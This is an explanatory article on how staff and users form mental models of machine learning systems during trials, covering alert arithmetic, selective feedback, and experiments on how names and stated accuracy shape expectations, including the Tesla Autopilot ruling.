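# How operators and users form mental models of machine learning systems during trials

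## What a mental model is and how a trial shapes it

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system does, which they use to predict its behaviour and make sense of what it has just done. Researchers in human-computer interaction borrowed the term from cognitive psychology to study how people handle machines. Machine learning systems are software that gets its behaviour from patterns in example data instead of rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use them to pick out patients who may be getting worse, child welfare offices use them to score incoming reports, and police forces use them to find faces in a crowd. Organisations often try a system on real work for a while to find out how well it works. The staff rarely start with a clear picture of when it will be right. They pick up or invent words for it, form expectations and act on them, and those expectations affect which of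 the system's errors anybody sees.

A person's mental model of a system need not resemble how the system works. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, give the example of a refrigerator, which anyone can use without understanding the thermodynamics. The person needs to be able to answer what-if questions about their own actions. They also need some idea of where the system goes wrong. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the American defence research agency DARPA, include the mistakes a system can make among the things its users have to understand.

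*Mental Models*, a chapter in a design guide by Google's People + AI Research group, gives the example of "automatic photo tagging". The term suggests that an app will tag photos as a person would, without the effort. The app may find every picture in which a friend faces the camera but miss some that show her from behind, where most people would recognise her at once. The line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong is its error boundary. Here it lies somewhere between faces and backs of heads, which a new user could not guess from the term.

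### Trust, reliance and folk theory

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to rely on the system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish it from reliance, which is observable behaviour, such as whether a person follows the system's advice. A clerk who thinks poorly of a scoring tool may still follow it because her manager requires her to. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI answers despite having low trust in them. They had high trust in human experts and rated them higher on knowledge, but found them socially harder to turn to and relied on them little. A mental model is distinct from both trust and reliance. An operator can have an excellent model of a bad system, know exactly where it fails, and trust it very little. Trust questionnaires are therefore weak evidence of whether staff understand a system.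 Of the 22 experiments on reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices, and experienced staff, such as a nurse in her tenth year, may behave differently.

A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a system works, usually one that people share. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020), following the researchers French and Hancock, defines it as an intuitive, causal explanation that guides what a person thinks and does with the system. People build these theories partly by using the system and partly through gossip and talk in their communities, according to *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024). Folk theories can also cover matters that a mental model leaves out, such as what the builders wanted. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses "folk" to describe the manner of explaining, whatever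 the person's training, and notes that researchers hold informal theories alongside their technical ones.

In a workplace, it is useful to distinguish one person's expectations from those that team members share with each other. Published research does not consistently make this distinction, or any other. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, complain that the field uses "mental model" interchangeably with folk theory and with sensemaking (the process by which people work out what is going on). Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies and found that how researchers studied people's models depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on theory. Two studies of "mental models" may therefore have measured quite different things.

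### Three ways to find out what someone believes

The obvious way to learn about a person's mental model is to ask. Interviews, including those in an early field study of office workers, can reveal beliefs that no researcher would have thought to test. Sanchez and colleagues mention a user who thinks that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells a version-control program which files to ignore. That user may send confidential data to an outside company as a result. But many beliefs about a system are tacit, and people asked how a tool works may make up a theory on the spot.

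A second method asks people to predict the system's output. Popowski and colleagues showed 1,250 participants a feed of political posts ordered by one of 25 ranking algorithms, told them nothing about the algorithm, and then asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. Participants predicted best when the algorithm followed a single coherent concept that they already knew and applied the same way, even when a large language model did the ranking. When any of these conditions failed, accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The method gives a numerical score, but only for the cases the researcher picks. A feed also shows its whole output at once, whereas a hospital operator may wait hours for the next alert.

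Researchers can also infer beliefs from what people do. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) proposes inferring players' models of a game's AI from records of their play as well as from what they say. This can reveal tacit beliefs without interrupting the work, but the same behaviour can have different causes. A nurse who dismisses an alert may not believe it, or may have three other patients waiting. Mueller and colleagues favour combining prediction tasks with interviews afterwards. This seems right, but few field trials have time for it.

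### Trials, and the arithmetic of an alert

A trial, or pilot, is the use of a system on real work for a limited time to find out how it performs. In a test on stored records, someone has already attached an answer to each case. Developers treat these answers, called the ground truth, as correct when they train or score a system, though they can be wrong. In a trial, the right answer may arrive days later or never. An operator runs the system, watches it, or handles its output for others. A user relies on the output in their own work. For example, a nurse who watches a screen of alerts and phones the ward is an operator, and the doctor who acts on the call is a user. One person can be both.

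Many of these systems give each case a score that should rise with the chance that the case is real. When the score passes a threshold, the system issues an alert that the case needs attention. Suppose a system examines 1,000 cases, of which 20 are real.

| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alert | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate, how common the thing is among everything examined, is 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false alert rate is the number of wrong alerts as a share of all the cases that should not have raised one, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are right: 16 of 65, about 25%. In general,

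precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false alert rate × (1 − base rate)).

So "5% false alerts" and "three alerts in four are wrong" can describe the same system, which matters for police alerts as well as medical ones. Precision depends mostly on the base rate, the share of cases that are real. In a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 cases are real, the same system issues 160 right alerts and 40 wrong ones, for a precision of 80%. An operator who learned how far to trust an alert in one place would badly misjudge alerts in the other. Lowering the alert threshold also changes these figures, because the system catches more real cases but issues more wrong alerts.

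People may not reason about alerts this way. In the example, the system is 16 times as likely to issue an alert for a real case as for any other (80% against 5%), which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. An ideal user would multiply the starting odds of 20 to 980 by 16 and get 16 to 49. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after advice from an opaque algorithm, suggests in closing that they may not treat such advice as a signal with a known likelihood ratio. Its participants got no explicit feedback, so the experiment doesn't show what people would learn over weeks of a trial.

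Different people may learn different things from those weeks. If five nurses split the 65 alerts evenly, each sees 13. If every alert has a 25% chance of being right, a nurse will typically see three right ones, but about 13% of nurses would see one or none and about 8% would see six or more. Two nurses could then disagree sharply about whether the system works, even though each reasoned soundly from what she saw.

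### From a word to the evidence that comes back

Trials in hospitals, call centres, police forces and cars offer a chance to check whether the word used for a tool affects what people learn about it. The word suggests an expectation, which directs people's attention. What they attend to determines how they react, and their reaction determines what evidence they get back. Suppose an office introduces a tool as a "detector". Staff expect a detector to find what is there, so they read the files with alerts closely and follow them up, but skim the others and close them. After a month they know how the alerts turned out but have learned nothing about the closed files. They still believe that the tool detects things, though little in that month could have shown them otherwise.

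Each link has some support. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) reports that the names and metaphors designers attach to a system affect how people experience it. The last link completes a loop that Popowski and colleagues draw from older work on mental models, in which people notice what a system does, fit it into a representation, act on that representation, and learn from the response.

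*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with clinicians. One group of 125 saw the AI's predictions even when they were inaccurate, while the researchers withheld the inaccurate ones from another group of 134. Withholding them restored part of the accuracy lost to inaccurate predictions. It also led clinicians to miss more of the cases that needed treatment, though this effect appeared only among those new to AI. These newcomers may have taken the absence of a prediction to mean that no treatment was needed.

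The sequence could still be wrong, or its steps could happen in a different order. Staff may choose the word after a bad first week, as when they give a tool a mocking nickname. Workload may determine how they react, regardless of what they expect.

The final link has the most research behind it. Selective feedback means learning the outcomes of only some cases, usually those the system flagged. In the 1,000-case example, staff who follow up every alert find 16 real cases and 49 wrong alerts. The four misses are among the 935 cases that nobody opened. If the system had missed 40, staff would still see the same 65 alerts. This is a blind spot, a kind of error that the people in charge are not in a position to notice.

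Three experiments in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) support the idea that when people don't see an outcome, they store the one they think most likely, as if it had happened. If this carries over to a trial, an operator who takes silence to mean safety will remember 935 quiet cases as successes. However, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) found in *Constructivist Coding* that selective and biased feedback did not impair performance in a simple decision task, because people reconstructed their experience from general knowledge of the task. Filling gaps this way may work well enough when that knowledge is sound, but staff who have just met a new system have little of it, so the finding may not extend to them.

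The same gap can affect the system itself before any trial begins. Researchers call labels selective when a human decision determines whether anyone sees the true outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates how likely the outcome is only among people whom someone already thought likely to have it, a narrower group than the model's buyers suppose.

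In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. The models learned to predict whether a patient would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. Among tested patients they scored 0.740 to 0.770, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Among untested patients they scored 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance, at predicting death and other serious cardiac events within 30 days.

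Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to doctors' choices about whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG gets the invasive test only if something else is worrying, such as symptoms or a blood result, so among tested patients a normal-looking ECG can be associated with disease. A model given only the ECG learns this association and then fails on patients whom the doctors had no such reason to test. The two scores use different outcomes because untested patients have no test result, so part of the drop may come from the change in outcome measure. Still, a hospital that checked these models only on tested patients would have thought them useful.

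### How performance knowledge goes missing

Performance knowledge is knowledge of how often, where and under which settings a system fails. The people in a trial often lack it even though somebody else has it or could get it. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, studied how this happens between the data scientists who build a model, the software engineers who fit it into a larger product and the operations staff who deploy and monitor it. In 20 interviews, they identified 140 mismatches, which are problems that arose because one role made a wrong assumption that another could have corrected. The mismatches involved 232 pieces of information that somebody had failed to share, 36% of them about the trained model.

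Their findings support some entries in the following list better than others. This is a working list for sorting cases, not an established taxonomy, and one incident can fit several entries.

1. Nobody passes the knowledge on. Of the missing information about trained models, 11% concerned evaluation results such as false positive rates, and another 14% the model's assumptions, limitations and constraints.
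2. Someone reduces it to one figure. The system in the 1,000-case example gets 947 cases right and could go on sale as "94.7% accurate". A system that never issued an alert would get 980 right.
3. It leaves with departing staff. Lewis and colleagues did not count this loss. The risk looks greatest where outside contractors build the model, as they did for some of the government staff in the interviews.
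4. An update or a new threshold makes it out of date. Drivers have to revise their theories of a car when new software changes how it behaves, as *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) points out, and Google PAIR advises designers to consider introducing a product afresh after any change that users would notice.
5. Nobody records it. Runtime metrics, logs and user feedback made up 54% of the missing information about the environment in which models ran. One data scientist described investigations of bad predictions that went nowhere because the development team lacked the input data from the live system.

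Lewis and colleagues counted only problems that better communication would have solved, so we cannot tell from their figures what share of all failures these were. The interviewees were the researchers' own contacts, and most were data scientists. The study covered technical staff but not the nurses, call screeners and police officers who work with the output. Even technical operations staff were hard to find, as most interviewees could not name one on their team when the researchers asked.

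## Experiments on what a system's name leads people to expect

Staff who have no performance figures for a system still know its name and usually have a sentence or two of description. To find out how much those words matter, researchers describe the same system differently to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' expectations.

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* reports experiments with a travel-booking chatbot. The researchers told four groups of participants that the bot was modelled on a trained professional travel assistant, a shrewd travel executive, a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, and gave a fifth group no metaphor. Other people had already rated the professional as competent and warm, the executive as competent but not warm, the toddler as warm but not competent, and the teenager as neither. All participants then used the bot to choose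 a holiday from Montreal, with a hotel and return flights.

Five customer-support workers typed the supposed bot's replies, so every participant got human-level service. The workers did not know which metaphor a participant had seen. They answered from a fixed database and said they did not have the information when a question went beyond it. The researchers excluded 13 participants who suspected they were talking to a human, which left 140.

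On a five-point scale, people given a metaphor that suggested a competent chatbot expected its usability to be 3.10 on average, and people given one that suggested an incompetent chatbot expected 2.41. Those given no metaphor expected 2.99, so people seem to have fairly high expectations of a chatbot even without a metaphor. After the conversation, people who had expected little rated the chatbot higher than those who had expected a lot (4.02 against 3.58) and were more willing to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42). The researchers explain this by contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected.

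A second experiment, with 120 new participants, compared five warm metaphors, from the toddler up to the professional. Willingness to adopt the bot was 4.42 for the toddler and 3.35 for the professional. Only the toddler differed clearly from the others, and about 20 people per metaphor were too few to show much about the metaphors in between.

The modest metaphors also made people less willing to try the bot. When the researchers asked 80 people who had never used it how likely they were to try it, the competent metaphors scored 2.95 and the incompetent ones 1.50. An office that presents its new tool as an expert may therefore get more volunteers for a trial, but also more disappointed users, than one that presents it as a trainee, which may get a few pleasantly surprised users. In both cases, satisfaction scores from the trial would partly reflect how the office described the tool.

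These results come from an agent that performed well. An agent described as a "toddler" might gain nothing from low expectations if it also answered like a toddler. The researchers say that future work should vary the agent's competence. This matters for trials because a system on trial may perform poorly.

### "Algorithm", "computer program" or "AI"

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 people, most of them in Britain, one of ten terms for a system and no other information. The term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18% in how competent it seemed and 11% in how complex it seemed. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more competent than "machine learning", "algorithm" or "automated system". They also gave "computer" and "computer program" high ratings for competence.

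The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks. The term used for the system made no detectable difference. On a five-point scale, the average rating for every other term was within 0.14 of the average for "artificial intelligence", while the average ratings for identifying faces and diagnosing mental illness differed by 1.73. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human may have led participants to treat all ten terms as simply "not a human". It is also possible that a label changes people's general impression of a system but not their beliefs about which tasks it can do, which are closer to a mental model.

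In a second study, 622 people read a short story about a decision at work. Either a factory assigned a maintenance job to an employee called Chris, or a call centre evaluated Chris from recordings of his calls. Either a manager or a system made the decision, and the system was described by one of six terms. Participants trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" and a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". However, the "sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings for evaluating Chris and the least favourable for assigning him work.

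Langer and colleagues also used these stories to repeat part of an earlier study by Lee, who had found no significant gap in trust between a manager and an "algorithm" that assigned work. The new study found no significant gap for "computer program" or "robot", but found one for the other four terms. The researchers conclude that the choice of term could decide whether a replication succeeds. Their data support this less well than they seem to, because Lee's own term, "algorithm", was among the four that produced a gap. The two studies' different results for that term must be due to something other than wording, possibly chance.

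### Stating the accuracy in advance

A more direct way to set expectations is to tell people how often the system is right. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested this with a mock email program that highlighted sentences containing meeting requests. In early tests, people expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to fall short of most participants' expectations.

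In the first study, 116 participants tried a short demonstration and then saw one or more aids. One aid was a dial showing the program's accuracy as 50%. People who saw the dial expected the program to work about 68% of the time, compared with 79% among those who did not. Expectations may have stayed above 50% because people trusted the demonstration over the dial, or doubted that anyone would offer them a tool that was wrong half the time.

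Another aid showed four example sentences and how the program classified each one. It raised people's rating of their own understanding from 5.44 to 5.90 on a seven-point scale, but the researchers did not test whether people could predict how the program would classify the next sentence. A slider for the alert threshold raised people's sense of control from 4.67 to 5.62, before they had seen how their setting affected any real email.

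For the second study, Kocielnik and colleagues built two versions that were equally accurate but made different kinds of errors. Each of the 325 participants remaining after exclusions handled 20 emails with one version.

| | Version tuned to avoid misses | Version tuned to avoid wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Right alerts | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong alerts | 8 | 2 |
| Missed requests | 2 | 8 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
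| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 38% | 71% |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 38% |
| Accuracy as participants judged it | 71% | 58% |

Participants judged the version with few misses more accurate than the version with few wrong highlights, and accepted it more readily (5.65 against 5.12 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had expected the opposite preference. They think the likely reason is that misses take more effort to correct, since a user can ignore a wrong highlight but has to enter the meeting's date and time by hand after a miss.

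Two features of the design make the result harder to interpret. The answer scale ran from "never correctly detects meetings" to "always", which is closer to a question about sensitivity than about accuracy, and the version with the higher sensitivity scored higher, as expected. The counts in the table also imply that the two groups had different mail, with 13 real meeting requests for people using the version that missed more and 7 for the others.

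The preference may not carry over to a hospital or a welfare office, because participants opened every email and could see what the program had missed. Staff who open only the cases with alerts would notice false alerts but not misses, and might well prefer the version that these participants liked less.

Evidence that a warning makes people more accepting was mixed. Across both versions, acceptance after use was 5.40 with a single aid and 5.25 with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kocielnik and colleagues found a significant benefit only when they looked separately at the version tuned to avoid wrong alerts. They did this after the overall comparison had shown no significant effect, so the finding needs repeating.

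### Names on cars

A misleading name for a car's driver-assistance system can affect whether the driver watches the road. When the studies below took place, the most advanced systems on the market were at Level 2 of the industry's six-level scale. A Level 2 system continuously steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep supervising it.

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reported a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research group. Interviewers asked what would be safe to do while using systems called Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist, without naming the makers or describing the systems. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, according to the trade magazine Ratchet+Wrench (2019). Tesla described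 the steering function in its manual as a "hands-on feature", as Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot System Confuses Drivers About Extent of Automation* (2019) noted.

IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* identifies Autopilot as the name, of the five, most likely to lead drivers to turn their attention elsewhere. Respondents were not told who made each system, but Autopilot had been in the news for years, partly because of fatal crashes, so some were probably judging Tesla's reputation along with the name.

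A 2020 experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, used two invented names for the same real system. It gave 90 people a short training session on the system and then had them drive the same vehicle. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" and half about "DriveAssist". Autonomous Vehicle International reported that, after the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. That is about 19 people against 5, with 45 in each group. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but its size is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 14 to 48 percentage points.

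The AutonoDrive group also had more false beliefs about the car. More than half thought it would slow down by itself on a tight curve, compared with 27% of the DriveAssist group, according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5. The AutonoDrive group was also more likely to think the car could detect vehicles to its sides and act to avoid them, although all the training materials said it could not.

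The training differed in emphasis as well as in the system's name. The AutonoDrive training emphasized capabilities and convenience, while the DriveAssist training emphasized limitations and the driver's responsibility. Both were accurate, as AAA Oregon/Idaho points out. The experiment therefore shows that a name and promotional training together can mislead people even when the information they receive is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the name.

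### California's case against Tesla

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of false advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's marketing had used both names since May 2021, along with a sentence about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and later concluded that both terms were misleading and broke state law, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge's ruling, quoted by Electrek (2026), described the names as part of a "tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

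The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to act on "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

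In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to set the DMV's order aside. It argues that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they do not make the car autonomous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). Tesla also argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. There appears to have been no ruling by October 2026. That month, in a separate private suit, an appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers bring class claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The drivers in that suit have asked the full court to take up the case.

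The IIHS survey does little to answer Tesla's first argument, since its respondents knew only a name and had read no warnings. The AAA experiment is more relevant because its participants had read a plain statement of what the car could not do, and some still believed the opposite. The experiment combined the name with upbeat training, which makes it hard to interpret as a study of names. But Tesla's advertising similarly paired the names with a promise of trips without any action by the driver.

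### What people said and what they did

Nearly all these effects come from people's answers to questions. Langer's participants did not use a system, and the IIHS surveyed people by telephone. Kocielnik's program logged what people did with each email, but the study measured "acceptance" by agreement with statements such as "I would use the Scheduling Assistant if it was available". In the AAA Foundation study, people given the upbeat training said they would be more willing to talk on a mobile phone while using the system.

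The chatbot logs in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* provide the clearest record of behaviour. The kinds of words people used did not differ significantly between metaphors, though their ratings of the bot did. People who expected a warm bot wrote more, averaging 101 words against 82, and stayed about four minutes longer. They also tended to ask more questions about what the bot could do. In a trial, users who ask such questions could learn more about where a system fails, but the researchers did not test what participants had learned.

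None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether experience corrects the expectations that a misleading name creates. Langer's questionnaires took 8 and 4 minutes on average, Kocielnik's email task under 11, and the chatbot conversations 15 to 20. Earlier work cited in the chatbot paper found that expectations formed before use still affected people's ratings of a service after weeks. In the AAA drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group came away thinking that the name oversold the car, which is a small sign of correction. But a driver who thinks this may still not know whether the car will brake for a curve, and measuring how much drivers learn about such limits would take weeks of ordinary driving.

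## How well people learn to predict a system, and what an update does

An older field study, *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007), followed eight people for six weeks, in an office rather than on the road. They reported to four managers in a university's human resources department, and none of the eight knew anything about programming or machine learning. A screen outside each manager's door showed a colour between red and green, which was the system's estimate of whether this was a good moment to interrupt.

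In the three months before the study, the researchers had prompted each manager once an hour to say how interruptible they were. The software learned which signals from the manager's computer, such as typing, open windows and the sound of talking, went with which answers. Its predictions matched the managers' own reports 94% to 98% of the time. The researchers then froze the software for the study so that they could compare people's beliefs with a system that stayed the same. Half the workers saw only the colour, while the other half also saw up to three of the signals contributing most to it at the time.

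Before the screens went up, the workers judged whether a manager was free by looking at the door, listening for talk and noticing who was inside. The software could detect talking, but not whether the door was open, who was speaking or whether the manager was in the room. It also did not use the manager's schedule, although the calendar was one of the inputs workers named most often.

The researchers asked the workers, in interviews roughly a week apart, which inputs the system used and how it combined them. Over the weeks, the workers named fewer inputs, and a larger share of those they named were correct. The number of correct inputs barely changed, from 2.1 to 2.0, so the share rose because the workers dropped wrong guesses. By the end, they still named, on average, only 1.75 of the inputs they had named in the first week.

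The workers sometimes ruled out signals the system used. One correctly ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound, because the colour had not changed after she talked with her manager in the office. The sound of talking mattered for all four managers. Her test was sensible, but the estimate combined several signals, so one conversation could easily leave the colour unchanged.

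### Why the larger picture stayed the same

The workers also had to explain how the system turned its inputs into a colour. Two thought it went through a list of yes-or-no rules, such as whether the manager was on the phone. Two thought it recognised what the manager was doing and looked up how important that activity was. Three thought it compared current activity with the manager's usual level, which was closest to the truth. One thought the manager set the colour by hand, as if with a remote control. Each worker's account changed little between interviews.

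The worker with the remote-control theory could reconcile it with anything the screen displayed. When the screen showed red and the manager was free, the worker said that the manager had finished her work but "hadn't hit the key". This worker was in the group that saw the contributing signals, and took them for reasons the manager had added to justify her choice.

Tullio and colleagues give several reasons why such ideas lasted. The extra information described single inputs and did not explain how the system related them to each other or to the months of training. People also patched their theories, as when one added a "confused" state to account for a screen that flickered between colours. The workers rarely discussed their ideas with each other, and some thought doing so would be cheating, although the researchers had not discouraged it. Those who saw the contributing signals did no better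 than the others, and mostly forgot a newly learned signal by the following week.

The workers also had little need for a better theory, because they could still listen at the door to decide whether to interrupt. They and two colleagues from outside the study filled in 43 short surveys at the screens, and reported relying on the screen for this decision in only nine. The interviews may also have helped keep their theories stable, since someone who has to describe the same system every week may repeat last week's answer.

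The researchers did not ask anyone to predict the colour, so we don't know whether the three workers with the most accurate theory could predict the system better than the one who believed in a remote control. The wrong theory could still have affected behaviour. A person who thinks her manager chose red will probably treat it as a personal request to stay away, while someone who thinks it was inferred from keyboard activity might knock.

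### What contact with a system teaches

The office workers all had about the same contact with their system. *Perceptions of Machine Learning*, by Harandi, Crowston and colleagues, examines a project in which some people built the system and others only saw its output. The project, Gravity Spy, is a citizen-science effort that helps physicists at LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, sort the bursts of noise that disturb its detectors. A classifier assigns an image of each burst to one of 22 known types or to none of them. Volunteers then also classify the images, and beginners get the ones on which the classifier is most confident.

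The researchers interviewed two volunteers and four members of the science team and read 425 forum posts. The classifier's developers knew that it depended on training images that experts had labelled, and that some of those labels had been wrong. The LIGO scientists helped correct the labels but otherwise knew little about how the classifier worked, and they were satisfied with its results. One of the platform's developers said that many people who receive only the end product don't think about what went into it.

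Volunteers had the least information about the classifier. The project deliberately hid details of the classifier's performance from them to avoid biasing their judgement. They relied instead on blog posts, general reading about AI and their experience of the project. One volunteer suspected that another forum user was a bot because the user's comment on an image did not sound like a human analysis, but the project had no such bots. Some volunteers knew that the classifier was supposed to learn from their work and asked whether it did. At the time of the study, the developers had not yet retrained it on the volunteers' classifications.

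This compares groups at one time, so it does not show that anyone's understanding changed with more contact. The developers knew machine learning before they joined, which may explain much of the difference. But expertise does not explain why volunteers were unsure whether their work affected the classifier, which the developers could have told them. The project had a good reason to hide the performance figures, because staff who know the system's output may stop giving an independent opinion. Many trials face the same choice.

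### Predicting outputs and predicting errors

Interviews show what people believe about a system but not whether those beliefs let them predict it correctly. Staff sometimes test themselves informally, as child welfare workers did when they guessed risk scores. Researchers have run the same kind of test with hundreds of people, and the results look contradictory at first.

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, tested whether people could predict a classifier that sorted pictures into baseball and not baseball. In an earlier experiment by members of the same group (Bos and colleagues, 2019), people had not learned to predict such a classifier over repeated trials and had tended to assume that it saw pictures the way they did. In the new experiment, 149 people recruited online each looked at 60 pictures in three blocks of 20. For each picture, they said whether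 it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer, and then saw its actual answer.

The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in each block, so a person who always expected it to be right would have predicted about 14 outcomes correctly. People who saw only the pictures tried to work out when it would fail, but averaged 12.0 correct predictions in the first block, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third. One participant wrote that only "my confusion" had changed during the experiment.

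Other participants got help in the second and third blocks. Under each picture they saw the four pictures that were most similar to it by the classifier's own measurements, which need not look similar to a person. Their average rose to 13.9 and then 14.3, clearly better than the other participants' but hardly better than always expecting the classifier to be right. They also became less accurate at judging the pictures themselves, falling from 98.9% correct in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% once the similar pictures appeared. Some of them had apparently begun to see the pictures as the classifier did. This could be a serious side effect in a hospital, because a doctor who is there to catch the system's errors needs her own view of the scan.

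Popowski and colleagues found that people predicted some of their feed-ranking algorithms much better than others. They call the more predictable algorithms available (the idea behind them comes readily to mind), compact (a person can hold it as one idea) and aligned (the algorithm applies the idea as the person would). An algorithm that ranks posts by their number of commas is not available, because few people would think of it. One that puts well-written posts on top if they have many likes, and badly written posts on top if they have few, is not compact. One that ranks posts by likes after adding random noise is not aligned.

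After some practice with feedback, participants predicted the five algorithms that met all three conditions with an average accuracy of 85%, compared with 54% for the other 20. The least predictable of the five, at 79.6%, was above the most predictable of the 20, at 61.6%.

Participants' main difficulty was finding the right idea. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that matched the algorithm closely or completely, and 125 of these had one of the five predictable algorithms. Those with a completely correct description predicted 97.5% of pairs correctly. The others mostly relied on ideas familiar from social media. When likes, replies and views played no part in the ranking, 44% of participants still thought they did. People whose first idea failed in practice often added more factors without saying how these combined, which made the new theory so vague that almost no result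 could contradict it.

A few people predicted well for the wrong reasons. One always put the shorter post on top and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm ranked posts by a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Length happened to correlate with the formula's scores in that collection of posts. Similarly, a nurse could predict a system's alerts very well on her own ward from a sign the system does not use, then find that her predictions fail on another ward.

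The baseball classifier also seems to meet Popowski's conditions. Baseball is a single, familiar idea, and the classifier was over 90% accurate on its full collection of pictures. Anyone who knows what baseball looks like could predict most of its answers on that collection by assuming it was right. But Glasgow and colleagues chose pictures on which it was right only 70% of the time, so the experiment mostly tested whether people could predict its errors, where the system departs from the idea people use to predict it. Popowski and colleagues say that predicting errors may require more knowledge of a system's inner workings than predicting its behaviour does. The baseball result is therefore more relevant than Popowski's to operators whose job is to catch mistakes, and it is also less encouraging.

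### Errors that people can learn

People can learn where a system fails if its errors follow a simple pattern that they can see. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours go past, and an AI called Marvin classifies each one as defective or not. The player either accepts Marvin's answer or presses a button to get the correct one. Accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong answer costs 16 cents, and using the button earns nothing. Players cannot judge the objects for themselves, because the researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so to earn much they have to learn which objects Marvin gets wrong.

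The payoffs show that accuracy alone is a poor guide to a system's value. Suppose Marvin is right 80% of the time. If all his errors are on small circles, a player who knows this accepts everything else and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object (0.8 × 4). If his errors fall at random, a player who accepts everything earns an average of zero (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16).

Bansal and colleagues identify two properties of an error boundary that should affect how easily people learn it. A boundary is parsimonious if a short description covers it. "Wrong for older patients with high blood pressure" is more parsimonious than a rule that adds "and for younger patients with low blood pressure". A boundary is stochastic to the extent that the description fails to separate errors from correct answers. If a system is wrong for 90% of older patients with high blood pressure, a doctor who has learned the rule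 will needlessly override the system for the other 10%.

Errors may also look random because the user and the system have different information. Two patients may look the same to a doctor but differ in a laboratory trend that the system uses. If the system is right about one and wrong about the other, the doctor sees no reason for the difference. Errors can also look random because the outcome itself is partly random, or because the model uses a simpler rule that fits unusual cases poorly.

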